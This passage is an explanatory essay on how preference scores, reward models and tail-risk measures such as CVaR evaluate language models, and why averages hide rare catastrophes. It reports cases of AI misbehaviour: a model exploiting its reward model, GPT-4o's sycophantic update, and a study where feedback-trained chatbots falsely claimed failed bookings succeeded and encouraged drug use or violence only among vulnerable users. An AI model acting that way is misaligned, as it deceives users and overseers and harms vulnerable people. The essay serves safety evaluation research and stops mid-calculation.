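# Average preference scores, tail risk and rare-event methods for evaluating AI systems

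## Preference scores, rare failures and how each is measured

A preference score is a number that summarises how often, or how strongly, people prefer an AI system's answers. Tail risk is the risk from very bad, very rare outcomes. Companies use preference scores to train and rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also need to estimate tail risk, because a model that pleases nearly everyone may still, on rare occasions, help someone make a poison or delete a hospital's records. About a thousand votes can produce a usable ranking of a handful of models, but estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event requires different statistical methods, many of which engineers developed for other machines, including self-driving cars.

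### How people compare two answers

A person sees a prompt and two candidate answers, and picks the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several forms this task can take. Raters can score a single answer from 1 to 5, but more often they place a pair of answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They can choose a tie on a five-point scale but not on an eight-point one, which has no midpoint. Developers usually reduce the judgment to a binary signal, A or B, before training, which discards most of this detail.

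Developers ask people to compare answers because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label does not show when they are.

The best-known public version is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models and learn their names afterwards. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, built a similar site for an experiment in which ten AI systems each trained a chatbot from the same raw model. Visitors could vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers discarded votes from people who had not had time to read the answers, which left 1,291 from the first round: 1,003 for one of the answers, 159 ties and 129 for "both are bad". The longer answer won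 72% of the votes that picked a winner, which suggests that length swayed people, although longer answers may also have been more useful. The ratings count each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie, so they don't distinguish two bad answers from two equally good ones.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to turn votes into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each competitor a hidden score s and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

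P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A should win 73% of the time with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable, a calculation known as logistic regression.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. A high score means that a system tends to beat the others in the pool, but it doesn't indicate whether any of them is good or safe in absolute terms.

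Two other ways of expressing the result are common. A win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins against a stated opponent, averaged over some set of prompts. It can be quite precise: in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) the company Reflection gives a predicted win rate of 56.5% alongside 56.3% measured with human raters. An Elo-style rating is the Bradley-Terry score on a stretched scale that resembles the one chess players use. Multiply the score by about 174, add a constant such as 1,000, and the formula becomes

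P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A gap of 100 points then means an expected win rate of 64%, and a gap of 400 means 91%. Arena's *FAQ* draws the comparison with chess, and LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, formerly used the name "Elo score" for what were in fact fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

Gaps between good models tend to be small. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the reference model, NVIDIA's chatbot, had a rating of 1,182, and the best of the ten newly trained models had 1,161. With a 21-point lead, the reference model would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons. Correcting for the length and formatting of answers reduced the gap to one point.

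### How the scores train a language model

The scores described so far each rate a whole system. Training needs a score for each individual answer, including answers that no person has read, and a reward model supplies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual way to build one. Developers take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

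They then train the reward model on the human comparisons. For each pair, the model computes a score for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into a probability that the chosen answer wins. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. The resulting score is a proxy for human comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading it as an absolute measure of worth. The score also combines many qualities into one number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, names helpfulness and honesty among them.

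Next comes reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Repeated many times, this pushes up

average of r(x, y) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the average runs over both prompts and answers. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and τ sets how heavily it weighs. Developers include this brake because a reward model makes mistakes, particularly on unusual answers, and training without restraint tends to find them. Reflection met the problem while developing its model Beam: an early recipe collapsed, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, when the language model came to exploit its reward model.

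Human votes are no longer the only source of comparisons, since another language model can make them more cheaply. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels and used a publicly available reward model for open-ended requests that have no automatic check. Where such checks exist, as in mathematics and much programming, developers can reward correct answers without using preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of reinforcement learning that uses only automatic checks. Preference scores therefore guide only part of modern training, mainly the part concerned with tone, helpfulness and judgment. Liu and colleagues observe that most preference-based methods still optimise an average, and that safety-critical uses may call for stronger guarantees.

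### Means, tails and failure probabilities

A commuter's drive to work takes a different time each morning. The distribution of these times describes which times are possible and how probable each one is. Its mean is the average, say 30 minutes. Its tail is the far end, which contains the very long, rare journeys, such as a drive that takes two and a half hours because a lorry has overturned. One such morning in ten years of work raises the mean by about three seconds, so the commuter could know the mean very well and have almost no idea how long the worst journeys are.

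To study the tail, the commuter must first define a failure event, a rule that classifies every journey as a failure or not. The rule could be "arriving more than an hour late" but not "a terrible drive", since two people could disagree about which drives were terrible. The failure probability is the chance of that event in a situation drawn from a stated distribution, called the reference distribution. Here it might be all working mornings in an ordinary year. If the commuter counts only mornings with snow, the failure probability goes up, even though the car, driver and road are the same. A failure probability is therefore incomplete without its reference distribution.

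The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. The commuter picks mornings at random from the reference distribution, counts the failures and divides by the number of mornings. Three late arrivals in 1,000 mornings give an estimate of 0.3%. The method needs no theory of traffic, and its estimates are correct on average. But when failures are rare, the sample contains very few of them.

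Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes drawing many answers to a single prompt and calculating the fraction with harmful content. A person, a fixed rule or another model has to judge which answers are harmful, and any of these judges can make mistakes.

### Agents, rollouts and two sources of chance

Harm can come from actions as well as words. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, gets the result back from software that runs it, and uses that result to decide on the next command. The ten systems in the experiment by Huang and colleagues were agents. Each had its own virtual computer, where it could run programs, read and write files, wait for jobs to finish and submit a trained model when it was ready. Over six days they started 5,391 jobs on a shared cluster of 64 graphics processors, and no person chose the training data or wrote the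 training code.

A rollout is one complete run of a system in a given scenario. A chatbot's rollout may be a single answer, while an agent's may take days and include thousands of commands, any of which could be harmful. Developers generate enormous numbers of rollouts during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's reinforcement learning used more than 100 million in four weeks.

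Chance enters a rollout in two places. One is the situation: which user turns up, with which request, and in the case of an agent which files and tools are there. The other is the output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. (The software can instead always take the most probable fragment, known as greedy decoding, which removes this second kind of chance in principle.) If q(x) stands for the probability that the model fails on prompt x, the overall failure probability is

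p = average of q(x) over the reference distribution

and very different models can share the same p. Suppose p is one in a million. One model might carry a one-in-a-million chance of failure on every prompt. Another might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A tester who sends one ordinary prompt a million times has a fair chance of catching the evenly spread fault and almost no chance of catching the concentrated one. To catch that, the tester needs a great variety of prompts. It also matters for misuse, because a person who stumbles on a prompt that always fails can use it again and pass it on.

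With agents, the two kinds of chance are hard to separate. The model samples an output at every step, and an early output changes the situation at later steps. For example, if the model deletes a file at step 12, the missing file is part of the situation at step 13.

### What scale does to a rare failure

If a system is used a million times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use happens once a day on average. If the uses are independent, at least one failure occurs on roughly 63% of days, and some days have two or three. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. The company had over half a billion users then, and CTV News reported that it had more than a billion by July 2026.

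Anthropic contrasts pre-release evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. If the true probability of failure is one in a million, a developer who draws 10,000 prompts from the reference distribution and gets one answer to each has a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

Preference votes do not obviously help detect rare harm, because they measure which model people prefer. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that optimise an expected preference cannot distinguish a model that wins on average but occasionally produces something catastrophic from one with the same average that never does. Votes can also miss harm that is not especially rare. When Huang and colleagues gave their ten agents the votes on their models and three more days of training, eight of the ten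 models gained on NVIDIA's in the style-corrected ratings. But one of the ten rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model helps with harmful requests. Visitors asking everyday questions would have had little chance to notice. This raises the questions of how much a preference average can reveal about rare harm and how to measure that harm directly.

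## Why a higher average score need not mean fewer catastrophes

An average preference score can reveal a rare harm only if the harm lowers the average noticeably, which it usually doesn't. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses lowers the average by only one ten-thousandth of the amount it takes off a single score. That amount is limited, because no answer can score below the bottom of the scale. The resulting drop in the average is much smaller than the random error in any preference score that a developer can afford to collect. One model can therefore have a higher average score than another and also cause more catastrophes.

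A higher average preference score does not prove that a model will cause fewer catastrophes. Only measurement can show whether better-liked models are in fact more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

### Two models

Suppose that people rate the answers of two models from 0 to 10. Leaving catastrophes aside, model A averages 8.2 and model B averages 8.0. Model A fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, for instance by recommending a fatal combination of medicines, and model B does so once in a million. The raters recognise every such answer and give it a 0. The two means are then

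A: 0.9999 × 8.2 + 0.0001 × 0 = 8.19918

B: 0.999999 × 8.0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 7.999992

Catastrophes lower model A's average score by about 0.0008 points, and it still leads model B by almost 0.2, so anyone who chooses by score will choose A. At 10 million uses a day, A will fail catastrophically 1,000 times a day, compared with 10 for B.

To reverse the ranking, a catastrophe would have to cost far more than 8.2 points. Let C stand for the number of points by which a catastrophe falls short of an ordinary answer. Averaged over all uses, catastrophes cost A 0.0001 × C and B 0.000001 × C. B overtakes A when the difference exceeds the everyday gap of 0.2:

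C × (0.0001 − 0.000001) > 0.2, so C > 2,020

For catastrophes to decide which model ranks higher, a rater would have to score each one at about −2,000 on a scale that stops at 0. The same calculation, dividing the everyday gap by the difference in failure probabilities, works for any pair of models. If scores stayed within the ten-point scale, A's everyday lead would have to shrink to about 0.0008 points before catastrophes could change the ranking.

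Whether 2,020 points is a lot depends on the harm. It is about 10,000 times the everyday gap, so a rater who uses that figure is in effect judging that one catastrophe outweighs 10,000 slightly better answers. Most people would readily agree if the catastrophe is a death and the better answers are better-worded emails. If the failure only wastes an afternoon of someone's work, A may well be the better model even though it fails a hundred times as often.

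### What a vote leaves out

Unlike a rating from 0 to 10, a vote between two answers doesn't show how bad the losing answer was. If system A loses one vote because its email ended a little stiffly and another because it told a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of painkillers, the two losses count equally.

The Bradley-Terry model also treats all losses alike. When only two systems compete, the fitted gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If A wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes against B, the gap is ln(5,500/4,500), which is 0.20, or about 35 points on the Elo-style scale. The gap is the same whether all 4,500 losses were near ties or one of them was the overdose.

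Collecting more votes on the same pair of answers doesn't show how much the difference between them matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider two pairs of answers. One pair includes an answer with an obvious spelling error, and the other includes an answer with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the alternative in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements equal importance. Its scores depend on how reliably people pick one answer over another, and people can agree about a minor flaw as reliably as about a dangerous one.

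Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the result with three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. A second model gives slightly better answers to the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 units each, and so wins two votes to one. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training algorithm that relies only on such comparisons can always pick the best available model. Two developers could agree on every comparison, and so produce identical data, but want different models because they disagree about which prompts matter most.

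Finer labels, such as "much better" and "slightly better", recover some of this information, but they do not come close to expressing a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The argument so far also assumes that the harmful answer loses its vote, and it may not. In the preference data used by Horwitz and colleagues, the answer labelled as preferred is, for some prompts, not the one labelled as safer.

### A drop smaller than the noise

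Catastrophes do lower model A's score by 0.0008 points, but detecting so small a drop would take millions of ratings. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the mean, of 1.5 points. The average of 10,000 ratings then has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.015 points, about 18 times the drop. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a developer would need about 13 million ratings of model A alone to reduce it to half the size of the drop.

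Even if the developer measured the mean perfectly, they could not detect the catastrophes from it, because a harmless model could also average 8.19918. To tell A from the harmless model, the developer would have to know what A would have scored without the failures.

Real leaderboards have the same problem. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 for the week of 16 to 22 November, with a margin of error of 3 points either way after 84,188 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking at 1,527, with a margin of 10 points because it had only 4,262 votes. If a model that wins half its votes begins to fail catastrophically once in 10,000 answers and loses the vote each time, its win rate falls from 50% to 49.995%. Its rating falls by about 0.03 points, roughly a hundredth of the smaller of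 the two margins. Shrinking that margin to the size of the drop would take several hundred million votes.

Arena's voters can't reliably tell the leading models apart even on everyday quality. The models ranked seventh to tenth that week were within two points of one another.

### What a high average does guarantee

If scores can't go below 0 or above 10, a high average does limit the number of zeros, because too many would lower it.

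That is correct, and the limit is easy to calculate. Count each answer's loss as the number of points by which it falls short of 10. A catastrophe loses 10 points, and no answer loses less than 0. If a share p of answers are catastrophes, the mean loss must be at least 10p, so p can't be more than the mean loss divided by 10. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity X that is never negative and any positive threshold a:

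P(X ≥ a) ≤ (mean of X) / a

Suppose losses are never negative and a catastrophe is a loss of at least 10 points. Model A has a mean loss of 1.8 points, so at most 18% of its answers can be catastrophes. Model B has a mean loss of 2.0, so its limit is 20%. The true rates are 0.01% for A and 0.0001% for B, so the limit is 1,800 times too high for A and 200,000 times too high for B. A has the lower limit even though its true catastrophe rate is 100 times B's.

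Nobody can tighten the limit using the mean alone, because a model that gave perfect answers 82% of the time and catastrophic ones 18% of the time would average 8.2. A developer who also knows the standard deviation can get a tighter limit from Cantelli's inequality. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit for A falls to about 3%, which is still more than 300 times the true rate. To guarantee by Markov's inequality that catastrophes occur no more than once in 10,000 uses, a model would need an average of 9.999 out of 10. For one in a million, it would need 9.99999. Neither average is attainable when people sometimes give a good answer an 8.

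Markov's inequality becomes exact if every catastrophe scores 1 and everything else scores 0, because the mean score is then the probability of failure. An average can therefore measure the risk of catastrophe, but a preference score mixes catastrophes with millions of small differences in tone, length and helpfulness, and gives the catastrophes hardly any weight.

### If the scale were right

An economist might object that the scale is just badly designed. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of some numerical scale, called utility. Only the average matters on that scale. If a catastrophe is 10,000 or a million times as bad as a clumsy sentence, it should have a correspondingly large negative utility, and model B will have the higher average without any special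 treatment of the tail.

Whitfill and Slocum take this route, still maximising a mean but changing the data that go into it. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers drawn from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, five people said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The payments were hypothetical, and each judgment reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Scores learned from these amounts predicted amounts in unseen data with 56% less squared error than scores learned from comparisons, though some advantage is expected because they were trained on the same kind of label. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, choosing the model with the highest mean on such a scale always selects the best one available.

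The objection is correct about true means, but a developer only ever has the mean of a sample. The theorem assumes that the data cover every prompt and every pair of possible answers, and a real sample is likely to miss the rare disasters.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million points each time it is used, its true mean loss is 1 point per use. In 99% of tests with 10,000 uses each, the disaster never happens and the estimated loss is 0. In nearly all the rest, it happens once and the estimated loss is a million divided by 10,000, or 100 points. These estimates are correct on average, since 1% of 100 is 1, but no single test produces an estimate close to 1.

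The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either. Statisticians calculate it from how much the scores in the sample vary, and in 99 tests out of 100 the sample doesn't include the disaster, so the developer gets a narrow margin around the wrong number.

Suppose a catastrophe in the two-model example lowers the score by a million points. The true means are then about −92 for A and 7 for B, so B is far better. If a developer tries each model 10,000 times, there is a 36% chance that neither fails, and A again appears to lead by 8.2 to 8.0. If A failed once in 100,000 uses instead of once in 10,000, B would still be clearly better, but the chance of seeing no failures would rise to 90%. Even with a correct scale, the measured ranking can be wrong if the sample is too small to contain the failures.

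People may also be unable to supply the scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked for payments out of a fixed total budget, which caps how much any one answer can count. They show two of their labels, drawn at random from the high and low ends. One is 6.34 for a complete answer instead of an error code, and the other is 0.13 for a slightly more informative definition, a ratio of about 50. These were mostly ordinary requests, and it is hard to say how much anyone would pay to avoid a poisoning.

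### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

If the mean gives too little weight to the tail, one can measure the tail directly. Statisticians and banks have several methods for this, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. All of these methods start from a loss L, a number that is higher for worse outcomes.

The exceedance probability, written P(L > t), is the chance that the loss is greater than a chosen threshold t. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) estimates a probability of this kind from answers to 700 harmful prompts. A classifier trained to recognise harmful text gives each answer a probability of being harmful, and the main result is the share of answers with a probability above 0.4.

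To find a quantile, we choose a probability first and then find the corresponding loss. The 99% quantile, for example, is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. Banks call it value at risk. *Beyond Average Safety* reports seven quantiles, from 10% to 99%, and with 700 prompts only about seven answers lie beyond the 99% quantile. A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how far it extends, so the 99% quantile could stay the same even if the worst 1% of answers changed from rude to lethal.

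Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, addresses that weakness by averaging over the tail. CVaR over the worst 1% is the mean loss in the worst 1% of cases:

CVaR = average of L, given that L is in the worst 1%

This improves on the mean, but 1% is still 100 times the frequency of a one-in-10,000 event. In a million uses of model A, the worst 1% consists of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are catastrophes and 9,900 are merely poor. CVaR averages over all 10,000, so the catastrophes contribute one hundredth of the harm of a single catastrophe, compared with one ten-thousandth in the ordinary mean. Model B has only one catastrophe among the 10,000 answers in its tail, so the contribution is one ten-thousandth even in CVaR.

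The effect on the ranking is easy to see if all the poor answers from both models score 4, a loss of 6 points.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8.1992 | 8.0000 |
| 99% quantile of the loss | 6 | 6 |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 6.04 | 6.0004 |
| Probability of a loss above 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Catastrophes at 10 million uses a day | 1,000 | 10 |

CVaR does put B ahead, by 0.04 points. But if A's poor answers scored 4.1 instead of 4, its CVaR would fall to 5.94 and A would appear safer, even though it would still cause 990 more catastrophes a day than B.

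*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to estimate CVaR on a limited budget, identifies a case in which CVaR ranks systems the same way as mean loss. CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 1% of runs. Suppose each system fails in fewer than 1% of runs and gets full marks in all the others. The worst 1% then contains every failure, so each system's CVaR is 100 times its mean loss and the ranking stays the same. For example, if a system loses 10 points in one run out of 10,000 on average, its mean loss is 0.001 and its CVaR is 0.1.

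Choosing a smaller tail can remove this dilution. Over the worst 1 in 10,000 uses, model A's CVaR covers only catastrophes, but in a test of 10,000 uses that tail contains a single answer. Estimating CVaR that far out requires the same rare observations as estimating the failure probability. Collecting them uses up the testing budget quickly because, as *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* notes, each run of a language-model workflow may take several model calls.

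Of the measures in the table, only the probability of a loss above 9 clearly separates the two models. This is the failure probability, an exceedance probability with the threshold set at catastrophe. But it counts one death and a thousand deaths the same if both exceed the threshold. Where severity varies that much, a developer needs several thresholds, or a failure probability together with an estimate of the typical damage.

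### Are better-liked models safer anyway?

The arithmetic does not rule out a link between popularity and safety. A driving-test score may predict accidents even though no accidents happen during the test. Similarly, a model that understands requests better might please people more and make fewer dangerous mistakes. If so, a preference score would be a useful sign of safety even though catastrophes hardly affect it.

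*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) warns against relying on averages because models with similar means can differ in the tail. The researchers gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three other language models, some of them also under test, scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined these scores into one measure of harm. In their main example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean of 0.46 and a CVaR over the worst 5% of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mean of 0.45 and a CVaR of 3.78.

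But in the other 54 of the 55 pairs, the model with the lower mean harm also has the lower CVaR. On these figures, ranking the models by mean harm gives almost the same order as ranking them by CVaR.

This agreement is partly arithmetic, because the mean includes the worst answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least harmful of the 11, has a mean of 0.158 and a CVaR of 1.689. Five per cent of 1.689 is 0.084, so the worst 5% of its answers account for more than half of its mean. A preference score is not calculated from these harm scores, so it has no such overlap. The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, far too few to include a one-in-10,000 event. Abhishek and colleagues show that average harm tracks fairly common harm, but this does not show that popularity tracks rare harm.

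Results on a test of everyday reliability are less reassuring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

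The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to get all 16 answers in a family of questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain families.

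The five models scored within about two points of one another on a single try, but their consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was the least consistent and failed two and a half times as many families as GPT-6.2 Astra. It had led Arena's general ranking the week before the exam came out. One case proves little, especially because most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which may matter less in Arena visitors' conversations.

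The exam also doesn't measure catastrophes. Miscounting mugs is harmless, and failures in 8 or 20% of families are not rare. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. Even so, on questions with clear right answers, models with nearly equal averages differed greatly in how dependable they were.

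Training experiments give more direct evidence, because they can change one thing at a time. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned language models using CVaR and a related measure instead of the mean, so that the models learned to do well against the opposing answers they found hardest to beat. Safety win rates were 1 to 3 points higher than with the same method applied to the mean, and preference win rates were no lower. They also compared models on the worst 12.5% of prompts, counting a win only if an answer was both preferred and safer. The best of the new models won 37% of the time, against 28% for the best model trained on the mean. However, that tail contains only 12 or 13 of the 100 prompts, and the reported standard deviations are around 10 points. In a starker case, from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent's model became much more likely to help with harmful requests during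 a round in which most of the models gained popularity.

To establish that better-liked models are safer, researchers would have to measure preference and safety on the same models, using a fixed definition of failure, a single reference distribution and enough trials to observe failures even in the safest model. One answer per prompt may not be enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that which of two models looks safer can change once each has answered every prompt a thousand times. The link would also have to hold between models with similar scores, because knowing that this year's best model is safer than a poor one from three years ago doesn't help someone choose between two models that are ten points apart.

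A correlation across generations could also mislead because newer models tend to be better liked and their developers may have spent more on safety, so preference scores and safety could rise together without either causing the other. A cleaner test would compare one model's failure probability before and after training on preferences, with everything else the same. If the probability fell for many models and many kinds of failure, preference scores would be some evidence of safety. But once developers train hard on a preference score, a model can gain points in ways that have nothing to do with understanding requests better, and the link to safety may then weaken or disappear.

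## How preference data and preference training can hide harm

Preference training makes a model better at whatever raters reward. If raters rarely see dangerous situations, their votes contain almost no information about those situations. If only a few people are harmed, an average over everyone hides it. If raters like the harmful answer, training on their votes makes the harm more common.

### What raters miss and what they like

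Suppose one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone who is about to stop taking a medicine they need. A set of 100,000 comparisons will contain one such prompt on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. The reward model will still score answers to these prompts, but it will extrapolate from comparisons about recipes, emails and code.

Raters can also miss harm in a conversation they have read. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often rate an answer long before any damage appears. People also cannot see everything an AI agent does, so a customer may give a thumbs-up to a message confirming a flight that the agent failed to book.

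Averaging causes a different problem. Say that a new version of a chatbot is slightly better for most people, who prefer it 60% of the time, but harmful to 2% of users, who never prefer it. Its overall win rate is

0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 0% = 58.8%

A version that harms nobody and that everyone prefers 58.8% of the time gets the same score. A developer could tell the two versions apart by comparing win rates across groups of users, but would have to know which groups to compare. Horwitz and colleagues note that an answer some people strongly like and others strongly dislike can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

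The best-known harm that raters like is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier findings that raters often prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones, and that reward models then learn to treat agreement as a feature of good answers. It concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That may be true of more data of the same kind, but developers can also change the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stated view and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced, though someone must first identify agreement as the problem.

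Ratings from real users suggest that preference data can hide harms other than sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

Users still rated conversations that had actually distorted their beliefs above average, but they rated those that had distorted their value judgments or actions well below average. Perhaps people notice a decision they regret more easily than a false belief. The data don't prove that users liked the conversations they rated highly because of the distortion, since the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

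### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how a preference signal contributed to a bad release. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened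 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the user ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, in this case covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

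Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, four employees say that users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees recall that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

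By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with harms that people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction still measures what users like.

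This failure was widespread, so it is an example of a faulty score more than of a rare event. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and a few hundred of them would probably have revealed it to anyone measuring flattery. More A/B testing with the same measures would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

The worst consequences may have been much rarer than the flattery. If sycophancy had pushed one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users into a crisis, that would have been 500 people. Nobody has established the true number. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the investigation, reports that company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, so the April update can't explain all such cases.

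### Training a model to single out vulnerable users

The GPT-4o update affected users in general. Williams and colleagues showed that training on user feedback can also produce a model that harms a small group of users while treating everyone else properly. They placed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, in four simulated settings, where it talked with people about personal problems, booked tickets, advised people who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

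Other language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like those in the most positively rated conversations and fewer like those in the most negatively rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about personal problems, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

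Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. In the personal-problems setting, they gave each user a short background. Some users came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging bad habits. The others came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first, vulnerable group, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and answered the other 98% appropriately. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

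A simple calculation shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose that an answer earns 1 point if the user likes it and loses 1 if not. The average scores of three possible models are then

sensible advice for everyone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96

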